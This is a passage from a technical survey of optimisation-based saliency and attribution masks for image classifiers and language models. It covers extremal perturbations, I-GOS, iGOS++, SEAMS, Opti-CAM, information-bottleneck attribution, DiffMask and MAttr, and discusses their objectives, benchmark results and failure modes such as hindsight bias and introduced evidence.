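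Most of the experiments used the raw class score of VGG16 and areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, with 1,600 gradient steps for each area, or 9,600 per image, compared with 300 for the original algorithm. Comparing the masks across areas ranks the parts of the image by importance. The 5% mask might show only the fretboard of a banjo, and larger masks bring in the rest. The *extremal* mask is the one with the smallest area at which the score reaches that of the whole image.

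The extremal mask would also show that no smaller mask in the smooth family is enough if gradient descent always found the best mask of each size, but nobody can guarantee this for a deep network. The mask sizes tried are also coarsely spaced, so a result of 20% only means that the 10% mask fell short.

The follow-up reports that the score rose consistently with area, up to the extremal mask, in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. The test compares only areas below the extremal one, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems that classifiers accumulate evidence steadily. If the test used the same six areas, an image with an extremal area of 10% or less passes automatically, because there are no two smaller areas to compare.

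For the pointing game, the method adds up masks of four different areas and smooths the total. On COCO with VGG16, it scored 51.5%, compared with 50.8% for RISE, 54.2% for Grad-CAM and 37.7% for the plain gradient. The original masks scored 37.5% on GoogLeNet. The plain gradient scored almost the same on both networks, so most of the improvement over the original masks probably comes from the new method rather than the change of network.

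The method still requires choosing the smoothing kernel, the strength of the blur and the list of areas. The researchers used smaller areas for COCO than for the PASCAL dataset because COCO's objects are smaller. They replaced the weights that trade off score, area and roughness with a choice of sizes, which is at least easy to interpret.

### Changing the direction of descent

I-GOS keeps the original kind of objective but replaces the gradient of the score with the averaged gradient described earlier, computed over scaled-down copies of the current mask. It uses the ordinary gradients for the area and smoothness penalties because they cause no problems.

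Each averaged gradient takes about 20 passes through the classifier, so Qi and colleagues use a *line search* to make as much progress as possible with each gradient. They first try a large step. If the objective doesn't fall by enough, relative to the size of the step and the gradient, they shrink the step and try again. On ResNet50 the method converged in 13 steps on average and took about 6 seconds per image at full resolution, roughly a third of the time the ordinary mask took.

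I-GOS also found better solutions to the same problem. At 28 by 28 on VGG19, it reached a lower final value of the ordinary objective at all three settings of the penalty weights, with 0.224 against 0.335 at the weakest and 0.610 against 0.679 at the strongest. This is more informative than a comparison of heatmaps because both methods had the same objective. I-GOS usually failed when the classifier's confidence was below 0.01 or its prediction was wrong.

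Khorram, Lawson and Li (2021) point out in *iGOS++* that the averaged gradient is the exact gradient of the average score over all the scaled-down masks. Minimising that average means finding a pattern that lowers the score at every strength, from faint to full.

Their own method, iGOS++, addresses a weakness of deletion. In a photograph of a tiger beetle, blurring a few points along the thin legs was enough to break the prediction, but showing the classifier only those points would not let it recognise a beetle. iGOS++ therefore learns one mask $m_x$ for deletion and another, $m_y$, for preservation, and requires their product to do both jobs. Writing $f(m)$ for the class score on the image under mask $m$, the objective is

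$$f(m_x) - f(1 - m_y) + f(m_x m_y) - f(1 - m_x m_y) + g(m_x m_y)$$

where $g$ contains the area and smoothness penalties. Both masks are low where the evidence is, so the preservation terms use $1 - m$ to keep the evidence and remove everything else. The product is low wherever either mask is low, so the final explanation includes pixels that either mask picks out.

iGOS++ also changes the smoothness penalty. It multiplies each difference in the mask by $e^{-(\nabla I)^2/\sigma^2}$, where $\nabla I$ is the difference in the image at the same place. A change in the mask is then cheap at an edge in the photograph and expensive inside a region of uniform colour, which helps masks follow thin parts such as legs.

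Khorram and colleagues tested the three algorithms on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives deletion and insertion scores for ResNet50.

| Method | 224 by 224 | 28 by 28 | 7 by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 0.047 / 0.496 | 0.115 / 0.556 | 0.226 / 0.600 |
| I-GOS | 0.042 / 0.585 | 0.106 / 0.599 | 0.161 / 0.663 |
| iGOS++ | 0.033 / 0.726 | 0.093 / 0.728 | 0.181 / 0.733 |

Insertion scores improved substantially at every resolution. Deletion scores improved less, and got worse at 7 by 7. The results on VGG19 were similar. At full resolution, insertion rose from 0.525 to 0.654, while deletion was essentially unchanged.

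iGOS++ optimises for something very like the insertion score, so its higher score is not surprising. In ablations at 28 by 28, a single mask optimised only for preservation scored 0.723 for insertion, almost the same as the full method, but a poor 0.132 for deletion. Adding a preservation term to I-GOS gave 0.510 for insertion and 0.204 for deletion, both worse than plain I-GOS. So the separate masks seem to matter, mainly because they let the method optimise two conflicting objectives without ruining either. Khorram and colleagues also used iGOS++ to discover that a chest X-ray classifier was relying on letters printed on some images.

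### Learning an order instead of a size

Extremal perturbations need a separate optimisation for each mask area, and a larger mask may not contain a smaller one. *Saliency as a Schedule* (Singh and Namboodiri, 2024) learns a single ranking of the pixels and derives masks of every size from it.

They adjust a map of importance values $s$, smoothed in much the same way as the masks in extremal perturbations, and turn it into 20 masks:

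$$m_k = \operatorname{sigmoid}(s - t_k)$$

A high threshold $t_k$ gives a small mask and a low one gives a large mask. At every step, a numerical solver finds the thresholds that space the masks equally in size. Since all of the masks come from the same map, each one contains the smaller ones. The objective adds up the class scores over all 20:

$$L = \sum_{k} \big[ f(1 - m_k) - f(m_k) \big]$$

The objective has no area penalty because the region sizes are fixed in advance. Moving a useful pixel up the ranking puts it into more of the kept regions and takes it out of more of the removed ones, and both changes lower the objective.

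Equal spacing is still a choice, however, and it gives little detail about small objects. If an object fills 5% of the photograph, only the smallest of the 20 masks can show much about which part of the object matters most, because the other 19 mostly rank parts of the background.

Singh and Namboodiri tested the method on three datasets of small images (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) with two classifiers, ResNet8 and VGG16. They compared it with the gradient, guided backprop (a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass), integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. With VGG16, the method's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.526 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.391 for the best baseline, and 0.615 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.469. The method scored best in 15 of 18 comparisons, and the other three were all on MNIST.

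None of those baselines is a learned mask. The paper compares its maps with those from iGOS++ and extremal perturbations only by eye, on a few ImageNet photographs, so its quantitative results don't show whether a ranking beats a well-tuned size penalty.

### Matching an output

All of the objectives so far push a score as high or as low as possible, so a preservation mask can overshoot the original score, as described earlier. SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced in July 2026, tries to reproduce the original output instead. It minimises

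$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(\tilde{x}) - g(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda_\alpha\, \alpha$$

where $g$ is any differentiable output of a fixed model and $\alpha$ is a budget for how much of the image to keep. The average is over random crops, rotations, blurs and colour changes of the masked image. If the original probability is 0.6, raising it to 0.9 now costs as much as lowering it to 0.3. For predictions that are already close to certain this makes little difference, since there is no room to overshoot.

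SEAMS optimises the budget $\alpha$ along with the mask. It rescales positive pixel values so that their average is $\alpha$, then cuts off anything above 1. One pixel's value can rise only if others fall, and the masks end up nearly binary without any sorting. The method again needs a relative weight for accuracy and size, $\lambda_\alpha$, although Trędowicz and colleagues kept it at 2.0 for every model and output. When $g$ is a probability, keeping another 1% of the image adds 0.02 to the loss, as much as missing the target by 0.14.

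A mixture of two copies of the photograph replaces the removed pixels, one heavily blurred and the other distorted with random rotations, swirls, colour changes and blank rectangles. The distorted copy changes at every step so that the mask can't depend on one particular background.

SEAMS is more general than its predecessors because, depending on the choice of $g$, it can preserve the probability of one class, the vector that summarises the image just before classification, or the separate vectors for each patch. In one test photograph of a sundae, the classifier assigned a probability of 0.47 to "ice cream" and 0.44 to "chocolate sauce". The mask for "ice cream" concentrated on the white scoop, and the mask for "chocolate sauce" on the brown drizzle, each with a budget of under 2% of the image.

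Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with nine other methods on ImageNet, using ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16, two vision transformers (models that split an image into patches and combine information across them). They removed pixels from least to most important, so here a higher average probability is better. On ViT-B/16, SEAMS scored 68.1, compared with 61.9 for DAVE (a 2026 gradient method for transformers), 59.3 for iGOS++ and 55.7 for extremal perturbations. On DeiT-III-B/16 it scored 71.6, with iGOS++ second at 65.3.

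SEAMS had a larger lead when only the top 10% of pixels were kept and each missing pixel was filled in with a noisy average of its neighbours. On ViT-B/16, the class probability was then 74.2% for SEAMS, 56.4% for DAVE, 42.8% for iGOS++ and 23.7% for extremal perturbations.

This second test strongly favours scattered pixels. On the smaller ViT-S/16, a random scatter of 10% of the pixels kept the probability at 51.6%, because the filling-in could reconstruct much of the photograph from it. SEAMS reached 58.8%, integrated gradients 28.3%, and a solid box at the centre 13.5%. Extremal perturbations produce compact regions by design, so their low score may be due more to the test than to the quality of the masks. With 20% of the pixels, SEAMS led the random scatter more clearly, 81.3% to 66.1%.

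SEAMS did worse when Trędowicz and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, using the same kind of filling-in. It came fourth on ViT-B/16, with an average probability of 39.7% (lower is better), against 23.2% for the best method and 27.4% for iGOS++. We would expect this from a preservation mask. Like the mask that kept one of two dogs, SEAMS tends to keep only some of several similar objects, so removing the ones it keeps doesn't destroy the prediction.

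The benchmark version took about 49 seconds per image on a single graphics card, compared with 40 for extremal perturbations and 22 for iGOS++. Running it for longer can improve the mask's score on its own objective while lowering its benchmark score. On 100 images, the probability in the 10% test was 79.6% with 50 steps and 73.1% with 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer optimisation makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels and the test fills the rest of its 10% with pixels that the mask doesn't distinguish.

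The masks are also sufficient only with the right background. Averaged over ten images, the class probability on ViT-S/16 was 0.934 when blur replaced the removed pixels and 0.682 when grey did. For a photograph of a spaniel, switching from blur to grey lowered it from 0.932 to 0.341. Trędowicz and colleagues regard the grey figures as conservative lower bounds, since the optimisation never used grey. That is fair, but the drop also means that some of the evidence is in the blurred colours and shapes around the kept pixels.

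They also ran the optimisation with five random seeds on each of two networks, ViT-S/16 and the convolutional ConvNeXt-Tiny. Masks for the same network correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 across seeds, while masks for the same photograph on different networks correlated at only 0.27 to 0.33. Randomness in the optimisation can't account for a gap that large, so the masks depend on the classifier, though they partly transferred. The top 10% of pixels from a ViT-S/16 mask kept the probability at 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with 43.9% for a random scatter and 67.7% for a mask produced using ConvNeXt-Tiny's own gradients.

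## Learning weights for words and internal features

A mask with a separate weight for each pixel of a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 values to fit to a single image, so the methods in the previous section use coarse grids and smoothness penalties. Researchers can also learn weights for the channels of a hidden layer, the individual values in that layer, the words of a sentence, or the components of a language model. The optimisation is much the same in each case, but the weights can overfit to very different things.

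### One weight per channel

Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, keep Grad-CAM's idea of adding up the feature maps $A^k$ of one convolutional layer, but learn the weights by gradient descent. For one image, they adjust a vector $u$ with one entry per channel:

$$S(u) = \sum_k \operatorname{softmax}(u)_k\, A^k, \qquad u^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_u \; f_c\big(x \odot n(\operatorname{up}(S(u)))\big)$$

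Here "up" enlarges the map to the size of the photograph and $n$ normalises its values. Multiplying the photograph by the result masks it, and the channel weights are chosen to give the masked photograph the highest class score. This is a preservation objective with no penalty on the mask's area or roughness.

VGG16's last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 14 by 14 values, so 512 weights replace 50,176. The form of the map matters at least as much as the number of weights. Softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so the map is always a weighted average of patterns the network has already computed from this photograph. It can be high only where some channel is high, and after enlargement it has little detail finer than about 16 pixels. This rules out most finely patterned adversarial masks, which is why Opti-CAM doesn't need the penalties.

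Opti-CAM does extremely well on its own objective. With VGG16 on ImageNet, masking a photograph with its map lowered the class probability by 1.3% on average (counting increases as zero), compared with 14.2% for Grad-CAM and 43.0% for extremal perturbations. The masked photograph scored higher than the original for 92.7% of images. Sicre, one of Opti-CAM's developers, acknowledges in the slides *Visual interpretability* (2023) that these measures are aligned with what the method optimises. Fake-CAM, a trivial map that keeps nearly the whole image, does even better on the first measure, with an average drop of 0.5%.

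Opti-CAM does less well on other measures. On VGG16, its insertion score was 59.2, compared with 64.1 for Grad-CAM, and it hit the labelled object in 61.4% of pointing-game trials, compared with 64.8% for Grad-CAM. Sicre attributes the lower insertion score to a bias in the test towards sparse maps. This is plausible, since nothing in Opti-CAM's objective makes a map small.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether pointing at the object is the right goal. VGG16's class probability fell by 67.2% on average when they kept only the labelled box around the object, and by 44.0% when they kept only the area outside it. The classifier therefore depended heavily on the surroundings, although some of both drops may have occurred because photographs with large areas removed are out-of-distribution inputs.

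The main drawback of the restriction is that each weight applies to a whole channel. If a channel responds to dogs, raising its weight highlights every dog in the photograph, including any that the classifier ignores. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2025), made this error easy to detect by training a variant of VGG16 with some connections fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect its output. The network still included the right class in its top five predictions 87.0% of the time.

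They then made images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part, and measured how much of each map's magnitude fell in the invisible part. The correct score is 0. Opti-CAM scored 32.7 out of 100 on one set of images and 32.0 on the other, worse than Grad-CAM at 22.7 and 21.6. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49. HiResCAM, which doesn't use a single weight per channel, scored exactly 0.

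A free pixel mask should largely avoid this error, because the area penalty removes pixels that cannot affect the score. Opti-CAM is far less able to fit noise, but it also cannot drop one dog and keep another.

### Noise on a hidden layer

*Information-bottleneck attribution* goes to the opposite extreme. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, learn a separate weight for every value in a hidden layer. At the layer they chose in ResNet50, that makes $28 \times 28 \times 512 = 401{,}408$ weights, eight times the number of pixel positions. They blend each value $R$ with random noise:

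$$Z = \lambda R + (1 - \lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2)$$

This is the removal operator from the first section, applied inside the network with noise as the replacement. The noise has the same mean and variance as the feature normally has, so the later layers don't suddenly receive values on an unfamiliar scale. The objective is

$$L = L_{CE} + \beta L_I$$

where $L_{CE}$ is low when the classifier still predicts the class, $L_I$ estimates how much information gets through the noise, and $\beta$ sets the price of information. The optimisation starts with almost no noise ($\lambda \approx 0.993$) and adds as much as each location tolerates.

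The estimate $L_I$ adds up, over all features, how far the distribution of $Z$ for this image is from pure noise. If a feature's value lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, its share in bits is

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1}{2}\right]$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is zero, because only noise gets through. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 0.64 bits for a feature one standard deviation from its mean and 2.08 bits for a feature three standard deviations away. Summing over the channels at each location gives the heatmap. In a photograph of monkeys, Schulz and colleagues found up to 3 bits per pixel on the faces and close to zero on the tree.

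Heatmaps in these units can be compared across images, unlike most saliency scores. But bits measure how much information the mask lets through, not how much a location adds to the class score. In the formula, an unusual activation gets more bits than a typical one at the same noise level, even if the classifier relies on both equally.

Zero bits has a stronger meaning, which is that noise has fully replaced the features at that location. If the prediction survives, the classifier didn't need them. Schulz and colleagues report that it usually does, with a probability close to 1. However, the guarantee applies to hidden features, and each of these summarises a patch of the photograph that overlaps with its neighbours' patches. Information about the pixels under a zero-bit location can therefore still reach the classifier through neighbouring features.

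With so many weights, the mask also picked up a pattern from the network's construction. Some layers skip positions in the grid they receive, so adding noise at those positions doesn't hurt the prediction, and Schulz and colleagues found that the learned masks "overfit to a grid structure". The grid is accurate in a narrow sense, since the later layers do ignore those positions, but it comes from the spacing of a convolution and is unrelated to what the image shows. They removed the grid by blurring the mask during the optimisation.

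The penalty weight $\beta$ still needs tuning. At the highest setting Schulz and colleagues show, the mask discards everything and the class probability falls to 0. Their method beat all ten baselines in five of six comparisons, but they tuned its settings on one of the three metrics used in those comparisons. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied the same idea to text by adding noise at a chosen layer of a transformer and summing the information for each token (a word or part of a word).

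### Hindsight bias

Schulz and colleagues note that their guarantee has a limit, since without added noise the network might still use information from a zero-bit area. This is a serious problem for text.

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, illustrate it with a counting task. They trained a small network to read up to ten digits and decide whether one given digit appears more often than another. For example, the sequence 8, 3, 8, 1, 8 has more 8s than 1s, so the answer is yes. An exhaustive search for the smallest part of the sequence that preserves this answer finds a single 8, because one 8 is still more than no 1s.

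This solution satisfies the preservation objective perfectly but misdescribes the network. The network was right on more than 99% of test sequences, and to do that it had to count both digits, not just look for a single 8.

De Cao and colleagues call this *hindsight bias*. Many words turn out to be unnecessary once the answer is known, but the network may have had to process them to reach it. Being able to drop a word therefore doesn't show that the network ignored it.

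The same thing happens on real text with BERT, a transformer language model, after it has been trained to answer questions about short passages. One question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage mentioned Stanford University along with several other places. The search kept essentially just the answer and dropped even the question. The model will return "Stanford University" when that is its only input, but this doesn't show that it ignores the question when the question is there.

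More careful optimisation doesn't help, since exhaustive search already finds the best possible mask. The objective itself has to change.

### DiffMask

In DiffMask, De Cao and colleagues' method, a small network decides which words to drop using only the hidden states that the fixed model has computed up to a certain layer. This makes DiffMask a mask predictor, a type of method that a later section covers. The network trains on the whole dataset, so it needs a rule that works across many inputs and cannot search for a subset of words that happens to work for one sentence.

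In the counting task, this makes the mask depend on the layer. At the bottom layer, each digit's representation contains no information about the question, so DiffMask can't safely drop any digit and keeps them all. The next layer combines each digit with the question, and from that layer on, DiffMask drops the irrelevant digits and keeps every 8 and every 1.

The objective counts the words kept and limits how far the output may move:

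$$\min \sum_{x} \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(\hat{x})\big) \le m, \qquad \hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

Here $z_i$ is the gate for word $i$, $D$ measures the change in the output probabilities, and $m$ is the largest change allowed. During training, the weight on this limit rises when the change exceeds $m$ and falls when it is within $m$, so the user chooses $m$ instead of a penalty per word. For sentiment classification, De Cao and colleagues set $m = 0.5$. If the model was originally certain of a class, this lets the probability of that class fall to about 0.61.

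DiffMask replaces each dropped word's vector with a vector $b$ instead of multiplying it by zero, because the zero vector may itself carry information. It learns $b$ together with the gates and uses the same $b$ for the whole dataset.

Counting words creates a difficulty for gradient descent, because the count doesn't change when a gate moves from 0.8 to 0.7. Soft gates have the opposite problem: a gate of 0.01 looks closed, but some information still leaks through, and later layers could amplify it. DiffMask solves both problems with *hard-concrete gates*, random gates that are often exactly 0 but still have useful gradients. For each gate, the computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

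$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \gamma}{\tau}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s\,(r - l) + l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\gamma$ is the learned parameter. With the settings $\tau = 0.2$, $l = -0.2$ and $r = 1$, the second formula stretches $s$ to the range from −0.2 to 1 and cuts off everything below 0. The gate is therefore exactly 0 whenever $s$ is at most 1/6.

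It follows from the first formula that the gate stays open with probability $\sigma(\gamma + 0.32)$. This probability is 99.5% at $\gamma = 5$, roughly where training starts, and 58% at $\gamma = 0$. The expected number of words kept is the sum of this probability over all words, which changes smoothly with $\gamma$, so gradient descent can reduce it.

De Cao and colleagues tested the methods on the counting network because they could work out the correct attribution for it. Its hidden states separated cleanly into those for digits that appear in the question and those for digits that don't, so they took the correct attribution to be an equal share for each hidden state belonging to an 8 or a 1. They measured how far each method was from this attribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 0.69. Exhaustive search and integrated gradients both scored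 0.27, a noise-based method by Guan and colleagues scored 0.24, information-bottleneck attribution scored 0.18, and DiffMask scored 0.00.

The test suits DiffMask well. The hidden states have only two dimensions, which makes the small network's task easy, and equal shares are the right answer only if attribution means identifying which states the network used. If it means measuring how far each digit pushed the answer, the 8s and 1s should get opposite signs. But the failure of exhaustive search is hard to dismiss, since the network clearly relied on more than one 8.

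DiffMask also has a weakness, because hidden states can contain information that the model never uses. If the small network can predict from layer 5 that a word is unnecessary, that information is present at layer 5, but the model may not use it until a later layer, if at all. De Cao and colleagues gave the small network only one hidden layer, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

On real tasks, DiffMask could mask a lot without harming the predictions. In a BERT sentiment classifier, it masked 46.3% of the input words, and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, went from 37.9% to 38.3%. In the Broncos example, a wrong candidate answer, "Santa Clara Marriott", stayed in the mask until layers 13 to 16 of 24. A search-based mask would drop it immediately, which would hide the fact that the model was still processing it halfway through its layers.

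### A mask that removes everything

De Cao and colleagues also fitted the gates and the replacement vector to one sentence at a time. When they did this on the BERT sentiment classifier, the optimisation masked all of the hidden states at every layer.

A mask that keeps nothing and still preserves the prediction is the ideal result under this objective. This works when the replacement vector is learned for a single sentence, because it then has only one prediction to reproduce. Gradient descent can turn it into a vector that makes the classifier output "positive" by itself, so the sentence is no longer needed. A vector shared by thousands of sentences cannot do this, because some of them are positive and others negative.

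The overfitting here is therefore in the learned replacement vector rather than the mask values. When De Cao and colleagues also stopped learning that vector, the masks no longer removed everything, but they still showed no meaningful pattern. The method needed both a learned replacement and training on many sentences.

Fitting gates to single sentences is still useful for checking the optimiser. For a small sentiment classifier and sentences of up to 25 words, De Cao and colleagues found the true smallest sufficient subset by exhaustive search. Hard-concrete gates found an optimal subset for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, a standard way of training random binary choices. The gates' word choices matched the search results fairly well, with an F1 score of 81%. A mask for one sentence is therefore usually close to the smallest one but often not identical to it, and even the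 smallest mask has hindsight bias.

### Masks in large language models

Newer work on language models has found replacements that don't need to be learned alongside the mask. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a model trained to fill in hidden tokens at every position, so its mask token already represents a missing word. The paper uses that token's vector as the baseline for integrated gradients. This baseline should be much closer to the training distribution than a vector of zeros, but the path from it to the input also passes through blends of the mask token and the real word, which don't occur when whole tokens are hidden.

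The replacement can also come from a second prompt. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, do this for masks on a language model's internal components, such as attention heads (which move information between tokens) or neurons. They run the model on two prompts with different correct answers. Where a component's mask value is low, its activation comes from the second prompt instead of the first. The goal is to find the components that must keep their original activations for the model to keep its original answer.

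Their method, MAttr, learns a single score $s_i$ for each component. At every training step it draws a random budget $k$ and sets the mask to

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$$

choosing $c_k$ so that the mask values add up to $k$. With scores of 2, 0 and −1, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, and a budget of 2 gives 0.93, 0.65 and 0.41. Every value rises with the budget, so the scores define one ranking that serves for all sizes, much like Singh and Namboodiri's ranking of pixels. There is no size penalty to tune.

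All the scores start at zero, so the first mask has the same value everywhere. Such a mask is a point on the straight path that integrated gradients averages over. Arora and colleagues prove that one step of plain gradient descent from this starting point gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients that is centred and weighted by how often each budget occurs.

MAttr came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark tests methods on models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Its score is the partly replaced model's preference for the original answer divided by the full model's preference, averaged over different numbers of components kept. A set of components that behaved exactly like the full model would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected components favour the answer far more strongly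 than the full model does. Preservation masks on images overshoot in the same way.

Arora and colleagues recognise this and add a second measure, based on how often the original answer still scores highest, with more weight on small sets of components. MAttr's advantage is much smaller on this measure. It beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the type of component. More frequent sampling of small budgets puts it ahead but somewhat worsens its score on the first measure.

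They also compared MAttr with hard-concrete gates and a simpler sigmoid mask. When trained for a single size, both did well on the benchmark's own score but worse than gradient times input on the second measure. Training them at many sizes improved both scores, but they still didn't match MAttr and took about 50 times as much compute.

MAttr fits its scores to a dataset of prompts, so they describe a task rather than a single prompt. Arora and colleagues test whether the scores generalise by ranking components on one task and using the ranking on another. In Llama, the rankings transferred well between some related tasks. The same two attention heads scored highly on subtraction, addition and a task about months. Overfitting to one task's prompts would not produce that agreement, although the tasks may share features of format as well as arithmetic.

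For individual outputs, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn something closer to Opti-CAM's channel weights. Averaging the weights that attention heads assign to earlier tokens is an unreliable guide to which tokens influenced the output. Their method, AT2, treats each head's attention as a separate feature and learns how to combine these features from the measured effects of removing tokens. They report that it performs about as well as methods that remove tokens many times for each output, with much less computation. Since AT2 learns from removals, it can also learn their errors, such as treating a token as unimportant because another one repeats the same fact.

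## Masks that exploit quirks of the network

When De Cao and colleagues fitted a replacement vector to a single sentence, the classifier gave the same answer with every word removed. A mask on a photograph can also meet its objective without showing what the classifier relies on, even when the replacement is fixed. Masking produces a new picture, and the classifier may respond to patterns in that picture rather than to what was removed.

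### Why the plain objective rewards patterns

With one mask value per pixel, the plain deletion objective fits 50,176 free values to one photograph. The only restraint is the area penalty, which adds up how much the mask removes, regardless of where. Lowering every value from 1 to 0.99 therefore adds about the same penalty as completely removing 502 pixels, roughly a 22 by 22 square.

A made-up linear classifier shows why patterns lower the score more than patches do. Half of its pixels, chosen at random, each add 0.01 to the score, and the other half each subtract 0.01. Removing a 22 by 22 square takes out 484 pixels whose contributions mostly cancel, so the score typically changes by about 0.2. Removing 484 scattered pixels that all add 0.01 lowers the score by 4.84, for the same penalty. Darkening all 25,088 positive pixels by just under 2% gives the same drop for the same penalty, and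 a person would barely notice the change.

In a linear classifier, such a mask at least identifies pixels that supported the score. In a deep network, though, the smallest change that stops the classifier from recognising a bird usually isn't a change to the bird. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) discusses two reasons for this. One is that tiny changes to many pixels add up, as in the linear example. The other is that each layer can amplify the change from the layer before, so the effect of a carefully chosen change can grow exponentially with depth. Gradient descent on a free mask tends to find these changes because they lower the score a lot for their size.

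Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, show a mask of this kind for a photograph that a classifier confidently recognised as a "tabby cat". The mask altered the photograph almost imperceptibly, but the classifier no longer recognised the cat. The mask doesn't show which part of the cat mattered, because the whole cat is still visible.

Fong and Vedaldi found more visible patterns. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim. They had applied the mask with a constant colour, noise and blur jointly, so using several replacements doesn't guarantee protection, although the penalties were ten times weaker than usual. In another photograph, the mask made sharp marks in the sky instead of deleting a pole. That example used the usual penalty weights, but with a constant colour as the replacement. They explain that constant colours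 and noise produce artefacts more easily than blur because both can create sharp contrasts.

Deletion masks seem more prone to exploiting the network's quirks than preservation masks. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) observed more artefacts in deletion masks, especially when a constant colour replaced the removed pixels. They suspect this is because a deletion mask for ImageNet can succeed by raising the probability of any of the 999 other classes, while a preservation mask has to support one particular class.

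But preservation masks can also create evidence that was not in the original image. In *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) learned such a mask without a smoothness constraint for a photograph of a barn. The masked image contained edges that formed an artificial barn.

### Introduced evidence

Even a patch placed by hand can mislead a classifier. Dabkowski and Gal point out that every way of removing evidence also adds some, which they call *introduced evidence*. If we cover part of a photograph with green, the classifier may treat the patch as grass, which could raise the probability of classes that often appear with grass, such as "giraffe".

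Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how grey patches affect a classifier. They used LIME, which greys out random regions of a photograph many times and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. The classifier assigned about 20.5% of 100,000 greyed images, made from 200 photographs, to three of ImageNet's thousand classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). When a generative model filled the gaps with plausible content, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

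This can distort an explanation badly. In a photograph of a freight car, greying out part of the car lowered its class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out the background while the car was still present lowered it to 0.003. Someone who trusted these numbers would conclude that the background mattered more than the car.

Agarwal and Nguyen also slid a 53 by 53 patch across 1,000 photographs. When the patch was outside the box around the object, a grey patch changed the probability by 0.09 on average, and a patch of generated content changed it by 0.04. Both patches covered the same background, so the grey itself probably caused much of the difference, although the generated content may also have restored some useful context.

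Some removal operators also leave evidence of the object in the image. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the entire bird in 1,000 photographs and tested a classifier that had identified 92.3% of the originals correctly. It still named the correct species 26.4% of the time when they blurred the bird, 13.3% when they greyed it out, 8.9% when they replaced it with generated content and 4.4% when they replaced it with noise. The bird's outline remained visible after blurring, greying or adding noise. In a separate test on 2,000 photographs, blurring the whole image left the class probability at 0.32 on average, so for some photographs no blur mask can destroy the prediction.

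Noise did best in the bird test, but it may not be the best removal operator. A classifier also stops naming the bird if the replacement adds strong evidence for something else, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the bird was cleanly removed.

### Scores on unfamiliar inputs

Introduced evidence is one reason to distrust a classifier's output on out-of-distribution inputs, and Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a more general one in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They reject, for a single trained model, the common complaint that we can't tell whether a score fell because information disappeared or because the input became strange. They argue that the cause is clear, because someone replaced the features and the model's output changed.

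They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. But on inputs unlike any in training, the model's output also depends heavily on the random initial weights and the settings of the training run. Hase and colleagues call an explanation that depends on these factors *socially misaligned*, because it conveys something different from what people think it does.

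One example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To explain its prediction for "wonderful", we might replace the word with BERT's mask token and see how far the score falls. The masked input is the same for every word and never appeared in training. Every explanation therefore depends on an output that the model didn't learn from the data.

This objection applies to some extent to all the methods described earlier, including I-GOS and extremal perturbations. Two networks trained from different random seeds could classify nearly every ordinary photograph the same way and still respond differently to grey rectangles. Their masks would then differ for reasons that have little to do with how they recognise objects.

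Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They removed the same random words with each method and used accuracy as a proxy for how closely the altered inputs resembled the model's training data. The best methods were BERT's mask token and a setting that stops the model from attending to the removed words. Setting the word vectors to zero gave accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than the mask token did. Averaging over plausible words from a generative model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

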